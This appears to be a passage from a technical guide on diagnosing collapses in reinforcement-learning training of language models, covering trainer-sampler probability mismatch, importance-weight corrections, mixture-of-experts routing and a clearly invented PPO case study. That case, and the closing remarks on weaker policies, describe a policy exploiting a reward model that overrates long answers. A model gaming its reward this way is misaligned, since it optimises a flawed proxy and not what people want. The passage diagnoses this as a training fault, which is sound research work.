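With only 64 test puzzles, differences of a few points mean little, but the reversal between truncated weights and score centring is large. PPO's result disagrees with *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026), where PPO runs collapsed with a low-precision sampler but not with stale data. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the denominator, since a clip that measures change from the policy just before each batch can't limit staleness. They tested the other denominator only in a related method of their own, not in PPO itself, but the explanation follows from the arithmetic. Teams that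 train asynchronously should check which denominator their library uses.

The 8-bit sampler's error stayed near 0.02 nats per token for all 40 steps, while the stale sampler's error grew about 100-fold. It grew because each update moved the trainer further from the sampler, and the outdated responses then biased the next update. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that the learning rate times the staleness predicts a crash. In the logs, a steady error from the first batch onward suggests a numerical cause, while an error that builds up and disappears at each weight transfer suggests staleness.

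### How small gaps add up

The per-token log-probability gap measures the mismatch alone. It compares the trainer and the sampler on the same token, with the same weights and the same preceding text:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{sampler}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the token in the first table above, it is log(0.21/0.20), or about 0.05 nats. A gap of that size hardly affects one token, but the gaps add up over a response. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the log ratio of an 8,000-token response has a standard deviation of

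$$0.02 \times \sqrt{8000} \approx 1.8$$

so a response one standard deviation from the mean is off by a factor of about six.

In theory, the trainer could correct for this exactly by weighting each response by its ratio. The last column of the next table shows why that rarely works. It gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted responses that would carry as much information as the weighted batch of 512. (The figures assume normally distributed log ratios.)

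| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Typical factor | Effective sample size out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 502 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 343 |
| 8,000 | 1.8 | 6 | 21 |

RLHF runs with answers of a few hundred tokens should therefore be much less affected by this problem than the reasoning runs where researchers usually study it. Real gaps aren't independent, though, and errors with the same sign add up faster. Li and colleagues' 8-bit sampler was off by 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. But after they corrected the individual tokens, the remaining bias in the updates was no larger than ordinary gradient noise, so a large total for a whole response doesn't prove harm.

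Marek and Ryabinin explain how a tiny but persistent gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities can still ruin a run. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives a token a probability of 50%, but rounding makes the sampler pick it 52% of the time. The token then appears in rewarded responses more often than the trainer's probability implies, so the update raises that probability towards 52%. When the sampler receives the new weights, the same rounding error pushes the token to 54%, and the cycle repeats.

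They call this push drift. At each point in a response, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)$$

Here $q$ is the sampler's distribution, $R$ is the reward or advantage, and $s$ is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token. The first part is the drift, which is zero when the trainer and sampler agree. The second part contains what the policy can learn from the rewards.

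GRPO subtracts the group average, but this doesn't remove the drift, because a response's expected advantage is still positive once it has started well. An exact value model would remove the drift on average, since it subtracts the expected reward at every token. PPO runs with a good value model may therefore be less affected by a mismatch than GRPO runs, but Marek and Ryabinin didn't test this.

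### The VeXact experiment

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learling via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a mismatch can ruin a run by itself. It compares the same training run with two sampling programs, vLLM and VeXact. VeXact, built for the paper, produces log-probabilities that match the trainer's bit for bit. It shares the trainer's model code and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and these add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size.

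The first comparison used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch without clipping, so neither repeated updates nor clipping could affect the result. With vLLM, the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward, on competition maths, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it stayed stable and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

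The second comparison trained the smaller model using GRPO with four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. The researchers tested vLLM with two versions of the importance ratio. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for the ratio, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When the ratio used the sampler's own probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero. Runs with two other random seeds and runs on a small Llama model showed the same difference.

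When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the usual warning metrics lagged behind the drop in reward. Two KL estimates, $k_1$ and $k_3$, stayed close to VeXact's values for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. They compared the current policy with the trainer's recomputation of the old one, so they couldn't directly measure a disagreement with the sampler. The gradient norm also spiked only after the reward had begun to fall. In the runs that used the sampler's probabilities, both KL estimates rose.

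The researchers found an earlier sign by looking at $-(\rho_t - 1)\hat{A}_t$, the part of the loss that changes with the ratio, separately for positive and negative advantages. With the trainer's recomputed probabilities in the ratio's denominator, the values for the two groups diverged, shifting more for negative advantages. With the sampler's probabilities, both stayed near zero. The mismatch was therefore skewing the updates before the KL estimates changed.

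Using the sampler's probabilities fixes the denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy. To test whether this matters, the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of past responses after each update in a separate check on school maths problems. Over the first ten steps, 17.3% of the token changes went in the wrong direction, such as a token with a positive advantage becoming less likely, compared with none when using VeXact.

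That zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so even a correct update would normally move some of them the wrong way. The check was small, and other teams should repeat it before they treat 17.3% as typical. The collapses are stronger evidence because they occurred with two algorithms and several seeds. Still, all the tasks were mathematical, the GRPO models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and no run used a learned reward model. The experiment shows that a mismatch can cause a collapse, but not how often this happens in RLHF.

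### Tests in order of cost

The cheapest tests only measure the mismatch. The later ones remove a suspected cause and check whether the failure still occurs.

| Test | Extra cost | Result that points to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Log the gap | None if the trainer already recomputes the old probabilities, otherwise one forward pass | Extreme gaps appear, or gaps grow before quality falls |
| Recompute saved rollouts | A few forward passes | Gaps are large with identical weights |
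| Make one update per fresh batch | More sampling | The failure still occurs |
| Raise the numerical precision | Little for FP16, slower sampling for FP32 | Gaps shrink and the failure goes away |
| Use matched kernels | Engineering work and slower sampling | Gaps are exactly zero and the failure goes away |

**Logging the gap.** In the GRPO runs with vLLM, the average absolute gap was small in every batch, but some tokens had gaps near 1 nat, so the two programs' probabilities for those tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7. The log should therefore include the same extreme values as for the importance ratios and the total gap for each response, as well as the average.

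Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they saw, so a growing mismatch can serve as a warning. They estimate that an extra forward pass takes about 25% of training compute. Running it on only one batch in 50 would cut that to about 0.5%.

Some gaps come from how the programs pass data to each other. If the sampler sends text instead of token IDs, the trainer may split the text into different tokens. Li and colleagues also warn about code that postpones long responses to a later batch. The current batch then contains too many short responses, even if every token probability is right.

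The engineer takes a batch of rollouts saved just before the failure, loads the weights that sampled it into the trainer, and recomputes the log-probabilities. If they still differ greatly from the sampler's, staleness and repeated updates can't explain the gaps. If the gaps disappear, the cause lies in the difference between the two sets of weights. Another quick test is to score the same response twice in the sampler, once by itself and once in a full batch. If the results differ, the kernels' output depends on the batch size.

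The same data give the effective sample size of the token ratios, as a share of the batch:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_t \rho_t\big)^2}{n\sum_t \rho_t^2}$$

If 1% of the tokens have a ratio of 10 and the rest have 0.91, the effective sample size is about 55% of the token count. In Li and colleagues' runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and stale weights, this share fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which a policy trained with truncated importance weights began to depart from one trained on-policy. By step 30, the difference between the two policies was 152 times the normal variation between runs. One half is a sensible alarm threshold, although the evidence for it comes from short runs on one kind of puzzle.

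**Updating the policy once per fresh batch**, with new weights transferred to the sampler before each batch, removes staleness and repeated updates but leaves the mismatch in place, as in the REINFORCE comparison above. If the policy still fails after as many updates as before, the mismatch, the learning rate or the reward could still be the cause. A run that normally passes over each batch four times needs four times as many responses for this test, so it is best to start from a checkpoint shortly before the failure.

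**One test is to raise the numerical precision.** Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but coarse steps. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its next number after 1 is about 1.0010. Qi and colleagues measured a sequence-level mismatch about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16 on long responses.

In another run, they kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the sampler in 32-bit precision (FP32). That run was stable too, but sampling was nearly three times slower. The slowdown may be acceptable for a test of 100 batches, and this setup leaves the trainer's arithmetic unchanged.

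Higher precision reduces rounding differences, but computers still get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. **Matched kernels** add the numbers in a fixed order, which brings the gap to exactly zero. VeXact does this for one training library, but other setups may need a lot of engineering, so this test comes last.

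For mixture-of-experts models, a small ordinary model is a poor substitute in these tests because it can't reproduce faults in how the full model chooses experts. Wang and colleagues therefore shrink the full model by grouping similar experts and keeping the most-used one from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The smaller models needed 50% to 87.5% fewer processors and showed the same kinds of anomalies when the researchers planted faults.

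### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder

A router picks the experts for each token. Its choice is all or nothing, so a rounding difference can send a token to one expert in the sampler and to another in the trainer. The change of expert then affects every later layer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two programs' outputs for an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model. In the ordinary model, the differences were small enough for rounding to explain. In the mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but a few were very large, and the large ones grew more extreme when the programs selected different experts in more layers.

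The importance ratio depends on the token's probability as well as on how much the trainer and sampler disagree. Suppose the trainer's log-odds for a token are 1 higher than the sampler's. The ratio is about 2.5 if the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.02 if it gives 0.99. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore acts mainly on unlikely tokens and can miss an equally large disagreement about a likely one.

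### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | Multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability over the sampler's, up to a cap of 2 or 3 | Leaves some bias and may need an extra forward pass |
| Sequence rejection | Drops responses with too large a total mismatch | Wastes responses and slows learning |
| FP16 | Reduces rounding differences in both programs | Very large or small values can fall outside its range |
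| Routing replay | Makes the trainer use the experts that the sampler chose | The sampler has to store every choice |
| GSPO | Uses one importance ratio for the whole response | Doesn't normally use the sampler's probabilities |
| Score centring | Subtracts the drift | Works poorly alone when rollouts are very stale |

The cap on the weights matters because exact weights can be worse than none. Yu, Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate for a trained mixture-of-experts model, and it was more than 20 times as high with exact weights as with no correction. A few very large ratios caused almost all of the increase, since tokens with ratios above 1 supplied 99.96% of the variance in the weights. Raising the small weights as well as capping the large ones cut accuracy from 34.8% to 6.0%, so a correction should cap only the large ones.

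Truncated weights help but may not be enough. Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 maths problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should be able to reach almost 100% accuracy. With veRL in BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% before it collapsed, and GRPO with truncated weights peaked at 82%.

Sequence rejection kept the policy stable in the same test, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%, compared with 99% for FP16. In the VeXact study, combining truncated importance weights with sequence rejection came closest to the runs without a mismatch. Rejection worked better when it used the gap at identical model weights than a ratio that also included changes to the policy.

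In RLHF, sequence rejection with a limit on total mismatch removes more of the longer responses, because they accumulate more mismatch. This may teach the policy to write shorter answers, so teams should log the lengths of the rejected responses. The VeXact formula sums $k_3$ over all tokens and sets a limit of 0.001, which gaps of 0.02 per token would exceed after about five tokens. Before copying that limit, teams should check whether their library takes the sum or the average.

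Switching to FP16 is the easiest remedy to try. Qi and colleagues found that the differences between algorithms almost vanished once both programs used it. Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large number and later divides the gradients by the same number, which common libraries do automatically.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues found much smaller benefits from FP16. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems and measured average accuracy on five maths tests.

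| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Sequence rejection | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

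Standard deviations over three seeds ranged from about 0.2 to 2.5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. FP16 may have helped so little because it doesn't force the two programs to pick the same experts. But Qi and colleagues saw clear gains from FP16 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Their runs collapsed or learned slowly without it. Most of the uncorrected models in the table, however, ended slightly above their starting accuracy, so a stabilising method had less to fix.

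The last row of the table is Yu, Zhao and colleagues' own method. Its cap is $1 + 2.3(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, so the cap is 3.07 at a probability of 0.1 and 1.02 at 0.99. The method had the highest average for all three models, but it beat simple masking by less than one point on each, and other groups have yet to test it.

Routing replay directly removes disagreements about which experts to use, and its storage needs are manageable. A model that picks 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 expert layers needs 384 bytes per token at one byte per choice, or about 200 MB for 512 responses of 1,000 tokens. Rounding differences inside the experts remain, so replay may still need a capped weight alongside it.

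Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response and clips that mean. If one token in a 400-token response has a ratio of 20 and the others have a ratio of 1, the mean is only 1.0075. One extreme ratio therefore can't dominate the update, but clipping affects the whole response.

Verma credits GSPO with stopping the collapse of mixture-of-experts models, but in the table GSPO has the second-best result for one model and the worst for another. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, GSPO stayed stable longer than truncated weights did, but with veRL its gradient norm became invalid after 1,200 steps.

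Score centring uses the sampler's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens at each position to calculate the drift, then subtracts it. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, this increased the running time by less than 1%. With a heavily quantised sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centring, 12% with truncated weights and under 5% with every other method.

With a milder 8-bit sampler, though, even the uncorrected run stayed stable for 800 steps. The evidence for score centring's advantage therefore comes from deliberately severe tests. Marek and Ryabinin assume that a mild mismatch does similar damage in longer runs, which still needs checking. For very stale rollouts, they recommend combining score centring with truncated or masked weights, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results.

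### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for the mismatch or remove it at its source. Qi and colleagues argue for removing it. Corrections can cost an extra forward pass, and they still optimise the trainer's version of the policy, although users will get responses from the inference software. In their tests, even the stable BF16 correction scored 34% on a competition maths test, compared with 39% for FP16. (A deployed chat model may run on different software again, so matching the trainer to the sampler closes only part of this gap.)

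Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to remove the mismatch completely. Matched kernels use the hardware less efficiently, and fast asynchronous training always leaves some rollouts stale. Higher precision can't fix staleness, because the weights themselves differ. The VeXact researchers take a middle position. They use an exact sampler as a reference for choosing the limits of a correction, since reward curves alone don't show how close a correction comes to training without a mismatch.

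The best fix depends on which source of error the tests find. For an ordinary dense model that trains and samples in turn, the obvious first fix is to switch both programs to FP16, because this is easy and leaves the algorithm unchanged. An asynchronous run needs a correction at any precision, along with more frequent weight transfers. Li and colleagues' method copies the weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half, which prevented collapses that token-level corrections had failed to prevent. For a mixture-of-experts model, routing replay with capped weights addresses both mismatched expert choices and the remaining rounding error, though none of these experiments tested that combination with a learned reward model.

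## Isolating the cause and confirming the repair

When a run fails, the order of tests matters because a rerun can take days, while tests on saved data take minutes or hours.

1. Stop the run and copy the checkpoints, rollouts, logs and run manifest. A restart may overwrite them.
2. Compare the failed checkpoint with an earlier good one in an independent evaluation.
3. Plot all the metrics around the failure and find the first one that moved.
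4. Run the tests that need only saved data, such as first-minibatch ratios, masks, the log-probability gap and relabelling.
5. Restart from a checkpoint before the failure with nothing changed, and see whether the run fails again.
6. Restart from the same checkpoint with one component changed, then with a different one.
7. Undo the change that worked, repeat the comparison with other seeds, and evaluate on enough prompts to trust the result.

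### Confirming that the run failed

A validation score can fall because of a problem in the evaluation. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used rewards from automated tests to train coding agents, which are language models that edit software through tools. In one run, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as it might if the policy had collapsed. But only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, and the researchers traced the fall to faulty task setup. If the other 112 attempts counted as zero, the 60 that reached the tests averaged about 0.43.

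In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the tool-call parser didn't match the model's format. New reward data or a lower learning rate would not have helped either run. In RLHF, a judge that times out or a changed chat template could mislead a team in the same way.

One safeguard is to evaluate the same checkpoint more than once. Du and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint four times, and the results differed by up to 2.4 points, or 0.8 points after they excluded attempts lost to software failures. Comparisons of good and failed checkpoints should also use the same sampling settings, prompts from outside the training set, and raters who don't know which checkpoint produced each answer.

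### Why the first metric to move may not be the cause

Finding the first metric to move shows where to look in the saved data, but some causes never appear as a change in any metric. A biased reward model and a low KL coefficient are present from the first batch, so neither produces a jump. Other causes may not be logged at all, such as a mismatch between the trainer and the sampler in a run that records only the trainer's probabilities.

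Noise can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose response length starts drifting at batch 100, by 0.1 standard deviations per batch, and the gradient norm starts drifting at batch 120, by 1 standard deviation per batch. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations goes off at batch 123 for the gradient norm and at batch 130 for length, even though length changed first.

Du and colleagues report a collapse whose cause could not be determined from the order of events. They were training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 449 coding tasks and stopped the run after 29 logged steps.

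| Metric | Average of first five steps | Average of last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Response length in tokens | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term of the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Agreement between sampler and trainer | 0.995 | 0.970 |

Attempts had shortened to 9 turns by step 17, when learning stopped, and to a single turn by step 25. In a typical late attempt, the model wrote its shell commands as text instead of calling the tool that runs them. Sampler-trainer agreement fell below 0.95 at step 21 and to 0.851 at step 22. In two of the last three steps, every attempt in every group failed, so the rewards provided no learning signal and only the KL term affected the updates.

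Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts from step 17 onwards, so the researchers ruled out infrastructure as the cause. They could not tell whether the fall in agreement helped to cause the collapse or only reflected how far the policy had moved from the reference model. The number of turns had halved before agreement dropped, which favours the second explanation. But a smaller mismatch could already have been skewing the updates, as it did in the VeXact runs before the KL estimates changed.

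Two tests would have narrowed down the cause. Recomputing the rollouts from step 22 with the weights that sampled them would show whether the sampler and trainer disagreed even with identical weights. Restarting from around step 10 with exact sampling would show whether the policy still stopped calling tools. Du and colleagues report neither test and say their diagnoses identify plausible causes without verifying them.

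In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how well a program can identify faults from training metrics alone. They planted 16 types of fault in 768 short runs on an arithmetic-style task and added 11 normal runs. The program's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named faults, was 85.5% for obvious faults and 42.2% for subtle ones. Its automatic repairs helped in 46% of cases.

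Real failures are probably harder to identify than these, because the researchers kept only runs in which the planted fault had produced the expected pattern. Several of their fault types, such as "KL explosion" and "entropy collapse", are also symptoms, so a program can name them correctly without finding what caused them. Metrics can narrow down the possible causes, but a team still needs experiments to choose between them.

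### Is it usually the algorithm?

Verma argues that the reinforcement-learning algorithm causes almost none of the failures people blame on it. He lists six other causes, each with a quick check, and recommends running all the checks before changing a hyperparameter.

| Cause | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Data | The starting model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks |
| Reward | The training reward rises while task performance falls |
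| Evaluation or reporting | The change is smaller than the normal spread between seeds |
| Connections between programs | The reward stays flat and there is no error message |
| Infrastructure | A healthy run dies suddenly, for example because the disk is full |
| Configuration | The run crashes almost immediately |

Verma's catalogue describes types of failure but doesn't establish how common each one is. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, of the software failures during the training of a large open model, 56% came from the program that generates responses, 36% from tool calls and the isolated environments where code runs, and 8% from other software. These figures cover breakdowns such as timeouts, so we can learn little from them about runs that finish normally but with a worse policy.

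The claim also depends on what counts as the algorithm. Verma treats the use of token-level importance ratios with a mixture-of-experts model as a configuration issue, but switching to sequence-level ratios means switching from GRPO to GSPO, which most people would call a change of algorithm.

One of Verma's own repairs is evidence against the claim. In a coding run with a 14-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and he blamed the symmetric clip range. The next run used Clip-Cov, which changes the clipping rule, and entropy held at about 0.28. That run also added a small KL penalty, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the new clipping rule contributed. Verma calls the changes a bundle of fixes. He traced a later collapse in the same project to the learning-rate schedule, and a final plateau to tasks that were too hard for the model.

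Verma's advice on order is still sound, because the six checks take little effort whatever the true proportions are. They need small changes for RLHF. The data check should test whether the reward model gives different scores to different responses to the same prompt. The reward check should also come earlier, since a learned reward model can be wrong in more ways than the answer checkers in Verma's runs.

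### Swapping one component at a time

The unchanged restart comes first because restarting alone can make a failure disappear, for example by clearing a memory fault. It also shows how reliably the run fails. If only half of unchanged restarts fail, a change that fixes nothing still has a 12.5% chance of passing three tests in a row.

| Swap | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
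| A trusted reward | The reward model, or its interaction with a setting, is implicated | The fault is probably in the settings, the updates or the code |
| A simpler optimiser | The value model, clipping or reuse of batches is implicated | The reward, the sampler or shared code is more likely |
| Exact sampling | The training-inference mismatch is implicated | The mismatch isn't needed for the failure |
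| Another seed | Chance plays a part, so later tests need several seeds | The cause is probably systematic |

**A trusted reward** for open-ended chat is hard to find. A known-answer reward, such as a target length, can test whether the optimiser still works from this checkpoint. An independent judge is closer to the real task, but scoring 200 batches of 512 responses takes 102,400 judgements. The replacement reward's scores need the same spread within each prompt as the original scores, or changing the reward also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

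**A simpler optimiser** makes one update per fresh batch and replaces the value model with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. It usually moves the policy more slowly, so a run that looks healthy after 500 batches may not have moved far enough to fail yet. Comparing the runs at equal KL helps to avoid mistaking this delay for a repair.

For **exact sampling**, the team uses matched kernels or the closest practical precision, and keeps the weight-transfer schedule the same. Otherwise, a slower sampler could also change how stale the rollouts are.

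Changing the seed often changes both the order of the prompts and the tokens the sampler picks, so it is better to vary these separately. If the failure always follows the same group of prompts, those prompts need inspecting. If it moves when only the sampled tokens change, chance is a better explanation.

A swap can also introduce a new fault. Du and colleagues used routing replay, but an early version was off by one position, so each token went through the experts chosen for its neighbour. The correlation between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities was 0.995 without routing replay, 0.750 with the faulty version and 0.999 after the repair. Because the faulty version appeared to work normally, a team that relied on it could have concluded that expert choice had not contributed to its failure. It is therefore worth checking that a swap has worked as intended before interpreting the result.

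### Reproducing a fault on a smaller model

Restarting a very large model repeatedly may be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues sorted the faults they had seen in large training runs into four groups, then built their smaller mixture-of-experts models for repeated tests.

| Type of fault | Typical symptoms | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and model state | Sampler and trainer disagree, or a checkpoint fails to load properly | Failed weight transfers, conversion errors, mismatched parallel settings |
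| Numerical | Wrong probabilities or gradients | Low precision, different kernels, different order of addition |
| Expert routing | Unusual or unbalanced choice of experts | Router errors, tokens sent to the wrong experts |
| Optimisation | Falling reward, rising KL, instability | Poor settings, reward or KL errors, weak gradient clipping |

They counted a fault as reproduced if the small and large models showed the same kind of anomaly, with metrics that moved in the same direction and followed a similar course over time, even if the size of the change differed.

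One training step of DeepSeek-V3.2 took 512 processors about 50 minutes, or 427 processor-hours. The small version took 64 processors 12 minutes, or 12.8 processor-hours. At those rates, a 100-step rerun would take about 1,280 processor-hours instead of 42,700. The reduction was smaller for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.573 to 0.255 processor-hours per step.

There is less evidence that small models reproduce faults. Wang and colleagues planted only two faults, both in GRPO runs on school maths problems. One switched off the policy's updates, which would stop any model from improving. The other lowered the numerical precision of the sampler's probabilities, which is a better test. A simpler small model, which kept only the most frequently used experts, also reproduced the expected signs. A version that merged experts couldn't train stably, even though it was meant to stand in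 for a working model.

Shrinking the model also made it much less capable. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.0% with 64 of its 128 experts in each layer, and to 48.0% with 48. A weaker policy writes different responses and gets different rewards, so it may not exploit the same flaws in a reward model. Small models are therefore most useful for reproducing code and numerical faults. A fault that doesn't appear in the small model may still exist in the large one, and any repair needs a final test at full size.

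### An invented run, from log to verdict

The following run and all its numbers are invented. A team trains a chat model using PPO with a learned reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.05. At each checkpoint, people compare the chat model's answers with the reference model's on 500 prompts.

| Batch | Reward-model score | KL from reference, in nats | Average length | 99.9th percentile of ratios | Win rate |
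|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 6 | 220 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 800 | 1.4 | 14 | 265 | 1.3 | 59% |
| 1,200 | 1.9 | 26 | 340 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 1,600 | 2.3 | 40 | 430 | 1.4 | 44% |

The team stops the run at batch 1,600 and copies everything. The win rate has fallen by 15 points since batch 800, well beyond the 6-point margin of error for a difference between two such evaluations. A second set of 500 prompts gives nearly the same result.

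Response length moved first, starting around batch 500, while the importance ratios barely changed. The reward model, the loss averaging or a real improvement in the answers could all have made responses longer. The team therefore turns to the saved data:

- All the ratios on the first minibatch of each fresh batch are 1, and the gap between the sampler and the trainer is small and steady.
- Responses with positive and negative advantages grew at the same rate, which counts against the loss averaging.
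- Among responses to the same prompt, the reward model prefers the longer one in 78% of pairs and people prefer it in 54%.
- When people compare answers from batches 400 and 1,600, they prefer the later answer in 36% of pairs. The reward model prefers it in 83%.

The reward model clearly overrates the later answers. But the policy was still doing well at a KL divergence of 14 nats, so a higher KL coefficient might have prevented the damage, though we can't tell from the saved data.

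Next, the team restarts from batch 400 with nothing changed, and the win rate again falls to 44%. When they restart with only one update per fresh batch, the win rate falls to 45% by the time the policy reaches 40 nats. PPO's reuse of batches is therefore not the cause, which leaves the reward model and the KL coefficient.

The team trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers, including many long answers. It rescales the new scores to match the spread of the old ones, so that the KL coefficient has the same weight relative to the reward. It then tests each reward model with KL coefficients of 0.05 and 0.10. In all four versions, it first trains the value model for 20 batches with the policy frozen. Each version runs with three seeds up to batch 1,600, with 800 comparisons per seed, or 2,400 per version.

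| | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.10 | Effect of the higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 44% | 55% | +11 points |
| New reward model | 57% | 60% | +3 points |
| Effect of the new reward model | +13 points | +5 points | |

The new reward model adds 13 points at the old coefficient but only 5 at the higher one. If the team had tested only the reward model, it would have credited that change with 13 of the 16 points the two changes gain together, and if it had tested only the coefficient, it would have credited that with 11. These add up to 24 rather than 16 because both changes prevent some of the same damage. The new reward model removes the incentive to write long answers, and the higher coefficient limits how far the policy can shift toward them.

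The failure needed both a biased reward model and a coefficient low enough to let the policy exploit it. Averaging each component's effect over both versions of the other attributes 9 of the 16 points to the reward model and 7 to the coefficient, but this split is only a convention.

The difference between the reward model's two effects, called the interaction, is

$$(60 - 55) - (57 - 44) = -8 \text{ points}$$

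The interaction combines four win rates, so its margin of error is twice that of a single win rate. With 500 comparisons per version, the margin would be about 8.8 points, and an interaction of 8 points could be due to chance. With 2,400, the margin from sampling alone is about 4 points. Real differences between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points would widen it to about 6, and the interaction would still be distinguishable from zero. The 3-point gain from raising the coefficient with the new reward model is not distinguishable from zero, because its margin is about 4.3 points.

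Finally, the team continues the runs with a coefficient of 0.10 to batch 3,000 to check whether the higher coefficient solved the original problem or only postponed it. With the old reward model, the win rate falls from 55% to 49%, and with the new one it stays at 60%. The team concludes that the old reward model overrated long answers and that the low coefficient made the damage worse. It keeps the new reward model and the higher coefficient, which does no harm and may help.

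### When a repair counts as confirmed

A change can improve a run without removing the fault, as the higher coefficient did with the old reward model. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a coding agent tries to fix a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent. The benchmark would score only how well the repaired agent performs, not whether the coding agent identified the fault. The proposal has no results yet.

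One of the planned faults is a data-centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Raising the target temperature by 5°C could restore good performance without fixing the sensor. Similarly, tighter gradient clipping in an RLHF run might stop a crash while the stored probabilities are still wrong.

**To confirm a repair, the team undoes the change and checks that the failure returns.** They restore the old component, start from the same checkpoint and train past the point where the run first failed, because a change may only delay the crash, as a lower learning rate did for Song and colleagues.

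When a repair contains several changes, undoing just one can be misleading. In the invented run, the run loses only 5 points when the team restores the old reward model but keeps the coefficient at 0.10, so the reward model might seem to matter little. The full failure returns only when the team undoes both changes.

**The gain has to hold across seeds.** If the outcome is whether a run crashes, counting crashes is enough. Suppose three runs with the change all finish and three without it all crash. If the change had no effect and any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the ones that crashed, this split would occur 1 time in 20. With five runs in each group, the chance of such a complete split is 1 in 252.

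For a gain in win rate, Verma uses a standard formula for the number of seeds needed on each side:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results between seeds and $\Delta$ is the gain the team wants to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With a standard deviation of 5 points, as in some of Verma's runs, the formula gives 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3, and about 99 for a gain of 2.

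Few teams can afford that many full RLHF runs, but a serious failure is usually easier to detect. In the invented run, the measured win rates vary between seeds by about 2.7 points, including sampling error. By the formula, one seed on each side is enough to detect a 13-point gain, although a team needs at least two or three to estimate the spread. Confirming the 3-point gain from the higher coefficient would take about 13 seeds on each side.

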